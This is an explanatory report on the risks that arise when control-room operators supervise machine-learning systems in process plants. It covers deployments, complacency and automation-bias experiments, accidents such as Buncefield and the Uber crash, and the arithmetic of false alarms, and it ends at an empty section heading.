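# Risk from the interaction of operators and machine learning systems in supervised industrial processes

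## Industrial processes run by learned systems under human supervision

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run day and night, and for most of that time automatic equipment adjusts them while a few people in a control room watch. Conventional control programs follow rules written by engineers. Some companies have now added learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning. In a few plants these systems move valves, but in many more they recommend settings, look for faults or search documents. The operator, the person in the control room or on the line, supervises the system by watching the process and has the authority to approve, correct or override what the system does.

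An operator and a learned system together can fail in ways that neither would alone. The operator may overlook an error because the software has been right for months, a habit psychologists call complacency. The operator may also reject correct advice, be unable to run the process by hand when the software fails, or act on a display that is wrong. Much of what researchers know about these failures comes from conventional automation or simulators, so it is important to know where plants use learned systems and what those systems do.

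### How a plant is controlled

The smallest unit of control is a loop. A sensor measures some quantity, say the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the value the operator wants, the setpoint, and computes how far to open a valve. The valve changes the flow, the level moves, and the sensor registers the result. Most loops use a formula known as PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

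u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t)dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and u is the signal to the valve. The three terms respond to how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An engineer chooses the constants, and anyone who has the formula can work out afterwards why the valve moved.

A plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops, and they run on a site-wide computer network, the distributed control system. Many plants also run advanced process control, a program that uses a mathematical model to coordinate several loops. The operator monitors all this on screens and can change a setpoint, or switch a loop to manual and set the valve directly.

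When a measurement crosses a limit, the control system raises an alarm, and the operator has to find the cause and respond. Operators can handle only a limited number of alarms, and the EEMUA 191 guideline, from an association of equipment users, recommends no more than one per operator every ten minutes in steady running. The Petromidia refinery in Romania used to generate more than two million a month, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. Its engineers brought the count below 50,000 with reporting software that helped them find alarms that repeatedly switched on and off or never cleared. Even 50,000 a month is more than one a minute for the whole site, so the refinery would meet the guideline only if about a dozen operator positions shared the alarms.

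The safety shutdown system backs up the alarms. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit beyond the one that triggers the alarm, whatever the controller or operator is doing.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper on nuclear plants from the Norwegian research institute IFE, sorts the uses of AI by their place among these layers. Bye defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including the operators. Basic automation forms the inner loop, the shutdown system adds a safety loop around it, and the control room completes the full loop. Maintenance planning, incident review and cyber defence are outside the control loop.

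The boundary between what is inside the loop and what is outside it is less firm than it looks in a diagram. A maintenance mistake can leave a hidden fault that surfaces months later during operation. A tool that searches old incident reports becomes part of the loop when someone uses it to advise the control room during a disturbance. In Bye's view, requirements should therefore depend more on who uses the output and for what than on the kind of software.

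### Where the learned system sits

Learned systems can take at least six places in this arrangement.

| Role | What the system produces | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct controller | Valve positions or setpoints that go straight to the control system | Watches, and may override it or switch it off |
| Adviser | Recommended settings | Approves or rejects each one before anything changes |
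| Virtual sensor | An estimate of something no instrument measures fast enough, such as product purity | Reads it like any other measurement |
| Fault detector | A warning that the plant is leaving its normal pattern | Responds when the warning comes |
| Alarm filter | A shorter or ranked alarm list, sometimes with a suggested response | Works from the list, and may open the full one |
| Language-model assistant | Answers in plain language from documents or plant data | Asks, checks the answer and decides |

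The right-hand column lists three kinds of supervision: operators approve every action, watch and step in when needed, or do other work until the system alerts them. A virtual sensor fits none of these well, because nobody approves individual measurements. If the estimate feeds a controller, an error can cause the controller to move a valve before anyone has checked the estimate.

How useful human approval is depends on the time available. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) use a quantity from power-grid operation called the last time to decide, which is the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to produce it. If a person must approve each step and this time passes before they do, the approval step itself becomes a hazard. The article covers power grids, railways and air traffic rather than process plants,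 but the same calculation applies to them. The railway companies in the article are exploring two designs. In one, software reschedules trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its parameters. In the other, a person and the software take turns proposing and checking solutions.

One chemical plant has moved from the first kind of supervision to the second. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column whose liquid level depends on two valves. Operators set the valves by hand because neither the ordinary control system nor advanced process control could hold the level well as the weather changed. Yokogawa, which supplied the replacement for manual control, describes the change in a customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and a reinforcement-learning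 algorithm, which improves by trial and error against a numerical score, learned to control the column there. Operators first typed its recommended valve settings into the control system themselves. The software then set the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022.

During those weeks, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the software, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The plant's staff say they were not worried, since they have safety instrumentation and can always switch the software off and return to normal operation. For this column, though, normal operation meant a person working the valves by hand.

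### What changes for the person supervising

Ordinary automation is not transparent and has often surprised its users. Learned systems still differ from it in ways that matter to operators.

Learned systems give no fault signal when they make an error. When the wire to a temperature sensor breaks, the reading typically jumps off the scale and the control system marks it as bad. A learned model, by contrast, computes a number from whatever input it receives, and a wrong number can look just like a right one on the screen. Designers can add a check on whether the input resembles the training data, but the check can also be wrong.

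Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the system now meets. A new feedstock, an ageing catalyst or a rebuilt heat exchanger can cause it. An Emerson vice president, interviewed for Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يضيّق الذكاء الاصطناعي فجوة التخطيط والتشغيل في مصافي النفط؟*, warned that models built from data alone may recommend things that break physical laws, or may fail in conditions absent from their training. Emerson sells a remedy, hybrid models that start from the physics and use plant data for calibration, so he has a commercial interest in the point, but it is a standard one. He also said that the 98.5% prediction accuracy that Emerson and Aramco report is the peak for selected catalytic reforming units, not an average over refineries.

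The evidence from Yokkaichi partly points the other way. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran stably for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But according to the company's customer story, a new version of the model went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The old version may still have been usable, and the new one merely better. Either way, the evidence covers only one column under the conditions of about one year.

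Retraining a learned controller changes its behaviour. An operator may have learned over some months how the controller reacts to a cold night, but the retrained version may react differently while appearing under the same name on the same screen. Engineers retune PID loops too, but they change only three numbers, which they can compare with the old ones.

Finally, the operator cannot see why the software acts as it does. The staff at Yokkaichi say that it makes valve moves humans would never think of, and they treat this as a chance to learn. But such moves are also the hardest for an operator to judge as clever or wrong. Bye, borrowing terms from research on automation, does not expect AI to offer "seeing-into" transparency, which would explain its inner workings, but he thinks designers might achieve "seeing-through" transparency, which explains the grounds for a conclusion.

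He doubts, however, that any of this creates new kinds of human failure. In his view, the person's role in relation to the technology matters, and that role may be much the same whether the software is learned or programmed. He adds that engineers can to some extent validate that a machine learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it as ordinary deterministic software. He treats language models differently. A system that answers correctly 94% of the time may suit some uses, he writes, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

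Determinism helps the tester more than the operator. Repeatable output makes a test result trustworthy for the inputs tested, but doesn't show how the system will handle other inputs. Bye may well be right about the kinds of human failure, but their frequencies, which a risk assessment needs, could still differ because the operator gets fewer cues that something is wrong.

### Deployments in late 2026

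Learned systems appear to act directly on the process in only a few plants. Public information on working installations comes mostly from suppliers, who publish savings but seldom failures.

The Yokkaichi plant is the best documented case. Yokogawa says that in March 2023 it became the first plant in the world to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control, and that the system uses 40% less steam than manual control. The larger case is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned controllers run acid gas removal, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas (Yokogawa, 2025). The company trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still apply. It reports that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less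 electricity, and needs far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Systems that only advise operators are easier to introduce, because a person decides whether to act on each recommendation. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, has AI-based models in live use at Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations that engineers ran in advance, and they recommend operating conditions within seconds. In one distillation process, daily steam use was 6% lower on average after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, though other changes at the plant may have contributed. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything, but the company is developing automatic transfer of the results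 to the control system, which would remove that review.

There is less evidence that refineries use learned systems for alarm guidance than the publicity suggests. Chevron and Honeywell announced a joint project in October 2024, and BIC Magazine reports that they expect to deliver an application that would give operators specific actions to take in response to alarms. The same article lists predictive maintenance as already in use at ExxonMobil, Chevron, BASF and others. ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched a fault detection product in September 2026. The company says the product's models learn the normal pattern across thousands of measurements and flag departures from it before conventional alarms go off.

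Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, is often described as a preview of the autonomous plant. Aker BP will run its three platforms from a control room in Stavanger. Two will normally have nobody on board, and the company wants the third to be unmanned for periods. Production is due to start in 2027, so there is no operating experience yet. The AI features are planned for later and include anomaly alerts, ranked action lists, shift plans and eventually one-button start-up. A vice president of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, writes in POWER that human operators must retain final authority. At Yggdrasil they would exercise it remotely, with no colleague on the unmanned platforms to check conditions in person.

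Counting the plants that have adopted AI can be misleading, as the US nuclear fleet shows. AI has been offered this year at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them, according to an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the two main families of language models there handle documents and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". One of them is NIVA, which Atomic Canyon (2026) and industry bodies made available across the North American fleet in August. It answers questions from industry records, with citations, and finds relevant past incidents. A troubleshooting module is still in development.

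The other family, from the start-up Nuclearn, is no longer clearly outside the control loop. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines live sensor data with maintenance records to diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time, and the company says that several nuclear plants already use it. In its announcement, the company mostly describes the users as engineers rather than control-room operators. By Bye's definition, the product stays outside the control loop only as long as nobody changes the state of the plant based on what it displays.

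*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that Purdue University engineers adjusted their reactor's power remotely and automatically in an experiment, a first for the United States. Automatic control is not necessarily learned, since a PID loop is also automatic.

### Risk, and an example reactor

Engineers define risk by the answers to three questions, which Bye quotes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of triplets (s, p, c), each giving a scenario, its probability or frequency, and its consequence. A probabilistic risk assessment is a calculation that fills in this list.

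Bye applies the questions to a learned controller on a tank. If designers confine it to a few inputs and a limited output, they can test it for its intended use, and this testing addresses what can go wrong and how likely that is. Back-up safety systems limit the consequences. The case for safety then rests almost entirely on the conventional equipment. Bye leaves open what criteria would establish that a system is confined, and whether there are unforeseen common causes of failure. Confining the controller also does not limit the operator, who has many inputs and can move any valve.

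A small example makes the questions concrete. Picture a reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel and carries the heat away. The temperature T follows a simple balance, in which C is the heat capacity of the contents:

C·dT/dt = heat from the reaction − heat removed by cooling

The heat from the reaction grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while the heat removed grows only about in proportion to the temperature difference between reactor and coolant. Past a certain point, each extra degree adds more heat than the cooling jacket can remove, and the temperature keeps rising. Chemists call this thermal runaway, and it can burst a vessel.

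A learned controller sets the flow of cooling water to a reactor. It reads the reactor temperature, the feed rate and the temperature of the cooling water, and it was trained on a simulator and two years of plant data. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C. One operator watches the reactor along with other equipment and can switch the controller off and set the cooling valve by hand. One high-temperature alarm sounds at 95 °C, and it uses the same temperature sensor as the controller. A separate shutdown system with its own sensor stops the feed and opens the cooling valve fully at 110 °C. All figures are illustrative.

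Suppose a new supplier delivers a more reactive feed, which the training data did not contain. The controller sets the cooling for the old feed, which is too low for the new one, and raises no fault. The temperature starts to climb by one degree a minute. At that rate, it would reach the shutdown limit fifteen minutes after the alarm, so if extra cooling takes five minutes to work, the operator has ten minutes to decide. In reality the operator has less time, because the climb accelerates. Acting in time loses a little product. If the operator acts too late or not at all, the shutdown system is the only remaining safeguard, and if that fails as well, the vessel may burst.

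Engineers have failure data for the equipment in this chain. Analysts often count the operator's response to the alarm as a separate layer of protection, but its probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what the operator has learned about the controller in the months before the alarm.

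## How operators miss or follow a learned system's errors

Suppose the learned controller on the example reactor has set the cooling correctly for six months. In the first weeks the operator compared its cooling flow with the feed rate every half hour and never found anything wrong. The checks took time away from other equipment, so the operator began making them hourly and then only occasionally. When the more reactive feed arrives and the controller sets too little cooling, the operator is not checking the flow.

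Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. It usually develops when a run of correct outputs leads people to check less, so they don't notice an error when it occurs. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) observe in *Human control of AI systems*, a review that concentrates on defence, that people trust a system more the longer it has performed well.

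The error can then do harm in two ways. In an omission error, the operator fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available. If the reactor software were an adviser, it might recommend less cooling while the water leaving the jacket was unusually warm, a sign that the reaction was giving off more heat than normal. An operator who approved the recommendation without checking the water temperature would be making a commission error. Behind both errors is a tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information, which psychologists call automation bias.

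### Why a better system can hide its errors

Let r be the share of decisions the system gets right, and d the share of its errors that the operator catches. The share of decisions in which an error reaches the process is then

(1 − r)·(1 − d)

Suppose a system is right in 90% of decisions and its operator catches 95% of its errors. Errors then reach the process in 0.5% of decisions. Engineers raise the system's accuracy to 99%, but the operator now sees errors so rarely that they check less and catch only half of them. Errors still reach the process in 0.5% of decisions, so the better software has not made the process safer. An analyst who assumed that the operator still caught 95% of errors would predict a rate of 0.05%, which is ten times too low.

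These figures are invented, and improving a system does not always have such a bad result. If the operator had caught only 80% of the errors at the start, 2% of decisions would have gone wrong. With the 99% system, only 1% would go wrong even if the operator caught nothing. A more reliable system can therefore be safer overall even though the operator is more likely to miss each of its errors.

### Missing what the automation misses

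In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) describe the experiment that first measured complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of a very similar experiment with 24 adults.

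In the 1992 experiment, a gauge drifted off centre sixteen times in each ten-minute block. If the routine detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press a key. For half the participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The experimenters told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

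In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. From the second block onwards, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults the routine missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Detection in the constant group stayed low. For the last twenty minutes the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant group improved but never reached the other group's level.

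The gap also appeared in the 1993 experiment, after about twenty minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, because everyone then detected the failures very efficiently. This matters in a control room, where an operator nearly always has other tasks.

In the 1992 results, constant reliability harmed detection. Within the constant group, whether the routine caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. The results therefore don't quite show that higher reliability makes people less watchful, though people often cite them as proof of it. Both levels of reliability were far below anything a plant would accept. The researchers suggested that complacency could limit performance even at 99% to 100%, but they did not test this.

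The automation was a scripted routine, not a learned system. But a learned controller that works for months without a visible error resembles the constant condition, and its operator has had those months, rather than two hours, to get used to it.

### Following wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated omission from commission errors in an experiment in the late 1990s. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters warned the students not to trust the aid completely and told them that the gauges were always right. The students could therefore settle any doubt by checking the gauges.

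When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

On events where the aid made no error, students with it were 88.67% accurate and students without it 83.68%, according to the NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*. The aid therefore raised accuracy by 5 points on these events but lowered it by 38 points on the events it missed. If every event counts the same and the aid never gives a wrong instruction, students would be more accurate overall with the aid as long as it missed fewer than about 12% of events. But the events that a real system misses are likely to be unusual, and in a plant the unusual events may well be the dangerous ones.

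Professionals make these errors too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review presented at the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, describes a simulator experiment in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. The review also cites systematic reviews which find that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of error.

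The experiments closest to process control come from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervise AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system that runs by itself until something breaks. An automated aid then names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against the simulated plant's readings before accepting it, and the researchers measure complacency directly by recording how many of the relevant readings each person looks at. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gives a wrong one. In three sets of these experiments, between 20% and 75% of the participants accepted it.

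Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people become more careful after seeing a diagnostic aid fail. During training, some of the 24 participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Participants who had experienced the misses later monitored the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors. However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully, and they made no fewer commission errors. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the results suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. An operator who knows that a learned fault detector sometimes misses faults may still trust its diagnosis when it raises an alarm.

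The amount of work the aid does seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of the task and found complacency and automation bias with all of them. Some participants who made commission errors did not look at the readings that would have exposed the wrong diagnosis. Others looked but discounted what they saw or did not take it in. Requiring operators to open a trend display before they approve a recommendation would therefore help only those who would otherwise have skipped the check.

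The AutoCAMS aid was not a learned system, but like one it gave no sign of doubt when it was wrong.

### Experiments with learned systems

Controlled evidence on learned systems comes mainly from medicine, with professionals as participants. Stein summarises a randomised study from 2023 in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with a model's help. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's output made no significant difference.

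A trial published in 2025 gave doctors answers from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, about patients with chest pain. The doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in the other. These average gains do not measure how often the doctors followed GPT-4 when it was wrong, which an engineer would need to know to estimate the probability of a commission error.

Neither result gives an error rate for a control room. The clinicians read a case and made a decision, whereas an operator watches a process that keeps changing and will work with the same system for years. Stein cites no controlled experiment in which plant operators supervised a learned system.

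Stein's own subject is the slower work of reviewing nuclear safety documents with AI assistance. Reviewers have months to decide, compared with minutes for an operator, and several people look at each submission. Stein expects this to help, but he also expects other problems to replace time pressure. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right and begin to assume that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. Each may also assume that a colleague has checked. He points to experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had failed to flag, though people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review because the tools are still new there. His argument would apply equally to the document assistants that US nuclear plants are now adopting.

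### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the assumption, made in all of the above, that people who check less are doing something wrong. Someone with several displays to watch can look at each only part of the time, and even the best possible schedule will miss some failures. In the flight simulation, a fault disappeared after ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every thirty seconds would catch a third of the faults, and with steering and fuel to manage, that might have been a sensible use of attention. On this view, a missed failure does not prove that a participant checked too little. To prove that, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the participant looked less often.

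*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates ideal monitoring for a flight simulation and compares it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

Moray and Inagaki's objection does not account for the 1992 results, though they are right about what researchers need to measure. Some participants in the constant group had automation that missed seven faults every ten minutes, and no ideal observer would neglect gauges that fail so often. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught over 80% of the faults it missed, and the researchers found no significant difference in steering between the groups. It seems the constant group could have caught more faults without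 doing much worse at their other work. The Berlin experiments address the objection more directly, because the researchers know which readings a participant needs to verify a diagnosis and can count the ones left unread.

A small calculation shows when less checking is reasonable. Suppose the operator checks the controller every τ hours, each check costs c in working time, and a check always reveals an error if there is one. Errors begin at random at a rate of λ per hour, and each costs L for every hour it continues. On average an error begins halfway between two checks, so

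cost per hour = c/τ + λ·L·τ/2

The cost is lowest when the interval between checks is τ = √(2c/(λL)), where c is the cost of a check, λ is the controller's error rate and L is the hourly cost of an undetected error. If a check costs €2, an error wastes €4,000 an hour and the controller makes one error in 1,000 hours, the operator should check once an hour. If the controller improves to one error in 100,000 hours, the best interval becomes ten hours, or about once a shift.

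This model suits an error that wastes steam or spoils product at a steady rate. In the example reactor the harm comes all at once. The temperature takes fifteen minutes to climb from 80 °C to the alarm at 95 °C, and the operator then has ten minutes to decide, so a check helps only if it falls within the first w = 25 minutes. Leave the alarm aside for the moment, and let A be the average cost of an error that nobody catches in time. For any interval longer than w, a check falls inside the window with probability w/τ, and

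cost per hour = c/τ + λ·A·(1 − w/τ) = λ·A + (c − λ·A·w)/τ

If λ·A·w is greater than c, the last term is negative, and the cost falls as the checks get closer together, until they are 25 minutes apart. More frequent checks catch nothing extra. If λ·A·w is less than c, checking is not worth the time.

If the controller makes one error in 100,000 hours, the dividing line is at A = €480,000. If the shutdown system fails once in a hundred times and a burst vessel costs €100 million, A is about €1 million. The operator should then check every 25 minutes, even though an error occurs only about once in eleven years. When A is this high, the best interval no longer depends on how reliable the controller is. In the sampling model for the flight simulation, the best strategy was likewise the same whatever the reliability of the automation.

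Few people could keep up such a routine for eleven years. But an operator who gives it up misjudges the risk, and so do plant managers who depend on operators to continue.

The operator also doesn't know the error rate λ. A controller that averaged one error every two weeks or so would still have about a 5% chance of running continuously for six weeks, about 1,000 hours, without an error. This calculation assumes a constant error rate, but a learned system's error rate can jump when conditions move away from the training data. A new feed is therefore a better reason to check the system than the time since the last check.

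### Accidents

On the night of 10 to 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a storage tank at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London. At about three in the morning the level gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow was not working. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

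The operators' failure to stop the flow was an omission error with conventional equipment. Like a learned system in error, the stuck gauge gave no fault signal, but the screen did show evidence that the reading was wrong, since the level in a filling tank should not stand still. British investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the preceding months, and that supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was full. A work routine can therefore produce over-reliance on an instrument that everyone has seen fail, although over-reliance is usually attributed to a long record without failures.

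The best-known death involving supervision of a learned system happened outside industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. It warned the driver, who had been looking at a phone, only a fraction of a second before the collision.

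The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The driver's job resembled a control-room operator's in having long periods when no action is needed, though a control-room operator usually has more than a few seconds to respond.

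Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, looked for such patterns in 60 accident reports, 30 from the US Chemical Safety Board on process plants and 30 from the NTSB on vehicles with automated driving. They assigned each report one main type of failure.

| Type of failure | Process plants (of 30) | Automated vehicles (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural or operating mistake | 8 | 6 |
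| Over-reliance on automation | 6 | 9 |
| Passive monitoring | 5 | 11 |
| Confusion about the automation's state | 4 | 3 |
| Maintenance or inspection | 7 | 1 |

Over-reliance and passive monitoring together account for 11 of the process accidents and 20 of the vehicle accidents. The difference may arise partly because people were mainly supervising in 16 of the vehicle accidents and 7 of the process accidents. The study did not test that link. In the process plants, human intervention fully succeeded in 2 cases and was ineffective in 25.

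The figures are less reliable than they appear. Wen and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT to extract the data from the reports. One author handled all the extraction, and the other two reviewed it informally, without independent coding. The low success rate of human intervention partly reflects how the cases were selected, because accident reports seldom cover accidents that operators prevented. Some of the cases have little to do with automation. The sample case in the article is an explosion that killed four people after a worker mixed incompatible chemicals by hand in a building with no working gas detector.

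The article makes clear that none of the 30 process accidents involved a learned system, so its conclusions about people and AI in process plants are an extrapolation. Stein does not cite an industrial accident of this kind either, and this literature documents none that investigators have attributed to the supervision of a learned system. This is weak evidence of safety because few plants let learned systems act directly on the process, the 30 reports were just the most recent from one agency, and suppliers seldom publish failures. An investigator might also record such an accident as operator error without asking what the operator had learned to expect from the software.

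## Rejected advice, ignored alarms and contested control

Suppose the engineers at the example reactor add a learned fault detector to warn the operator when the controller is cooling too little. Its alarm sounds a little more than once a day. For several weeks the operator checks the reactor each time and finds nothing wrong, then starts silencing the alarm without checking. When the more reactive feed arrives and the detector gives a correct warning, the operator silences it without checking the reactor.

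Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a system that is right. As with an omission error, nobody acts on the problem, but here the system did flag it. Engineers who try to prevent one of these errors can easily cause the other, because adjusting a detector to miss fewer problems also makes it raise more false alarms.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

If a dangerous condition is present in 1 hour of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those hours but falsely alarms in 5% of the others, only about 1.9% of its alarms are true. In 100,000 hours, it alarms in 95 of the 100 dangerous hours and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms are true.

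In general, let p be the share of hours that are dangerous, known as the base rate. Let h be the share of dangerous hours with an alarm, and f the share of safe hours with an alarm. Then

share of alarms that are true = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

An operator who works 1,800 hours a year with this detector will get about 90 false alarms and fewer than two true ones. A supplier who tests the same detector on data in which half the hours are dangerous will find that 95% of its alarms are true, because dangerous hours are far more common in the test data than in the plant.

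Detectors of this kind usually score how abnormal the plant looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, assuming that scores in safe hours and scores in dangerous hours follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangerous hours caught, of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
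| Low | 9.9 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| As in the example | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Higher | 8.3 | 100 | 7.7% |
| Highest | 5.8 | 10 | 37% |

Most alarms are false even at the highest threshold, where the detector also misses four in ten dangerous hours. To reduce both errors at once, the engineers need a detector that better distinguishes dangerous hours from safe ones.

Whether an operator should act on an alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true depends on what acting costs. There are about 53 false alarms for every true one, so acting pays only if it saves more than 53 times as much on a true alarm as it wastes on a false one. Checking another reading might cost €2 of working time, which is worth spending to avoid a loss of more than about €105. Stopping the feed might cost €50,000, which is worth spending only to avoid a loss of more than €2.6 million.

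The best response to a weak alarm is therefore often to check another measurement. Suppose the operator checks the temperature of the water leaving the jacket, and this check is as accurate as the detector and errs independently of it. If both indicate trouble, the chance of real danger rises to 27%, and stopping the feed is financially worthwhile once the loss avoided exceeds about €140,000. If both depend on the same faulty sensor, their agreement is very weak evidence of danger.

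### Responding to alarms and to silence

A warning system gives its user information both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from action while it is silent. "Reliance" has a narrower meaning here than in "over-reliance".

Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on how often silence means safety. With the detector in the example, about one in 19,000 hours without an alarm is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 hours if there were no detector. The operator therefore has good reason to rely on its silence, but much weaker reason to comply with its alarms.

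People do not follow this ideal closely. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* tested students who judged a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were integrated into the display the students were judging. People evidently don't stop complying with a bad alarm at once, but the experiment was too short to show what they would do after a year with one.

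Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether people's responses to alarms and to all-clears affect each other. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3 was among them, a task that resembles luggage screening. In the aided rounds, they first saw a red cue if the system judged that the digit was present or a green cue if it judged that it was absent. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The group with the more accurate red cues relied on the green ones, while the other group made no measurable use of equally accurate green cues. False alarms had made students distrust the all-clears as well. Less accurate green cues, however, had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones.

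Students in all four groups would have done better if they had followed the cues. This is measurable under-reliance, but the conditions were very different from those in a plant. Half of the grids contained the digit, and the students learned after each one whether they had been right. An operator may wait months for a true alarm and may never find out about a miss.

The kind of false alarm also matters. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, used a driving simulator to compare random collision warnings with warnings in situations that the software judged hazardous but the driver did not. The two kinds affected trust and compliance differently. This is a reason to show operators which measurements caused a learned detector's alarm, since otherwise they can't tell a random error from excessive caution.

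Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, put reliance into a formula. Their simulated operator estimates the hazard on a scale where 100 means disaster, and stops the process when the estimate passes a limit. If the AI is silent, the operator tolerates more:

limit in silence = limit with alarm + k·(100 − limit with alarm)

Here k, which runs from 0 to 1, is the operator's confidence that the AI misses nothing. If the limit with an alarm is 80 and k is 0.5, the limit without an alarm is 90. At k = 1 the operator never stops the process without an alarm, and at k = 0 the alarm makes no difference. The simulated operator can also pause to gather information before deciding. In the simulations, the best strategy depended on how fast the hazard developed and how often the AI made each kind of error.

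### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

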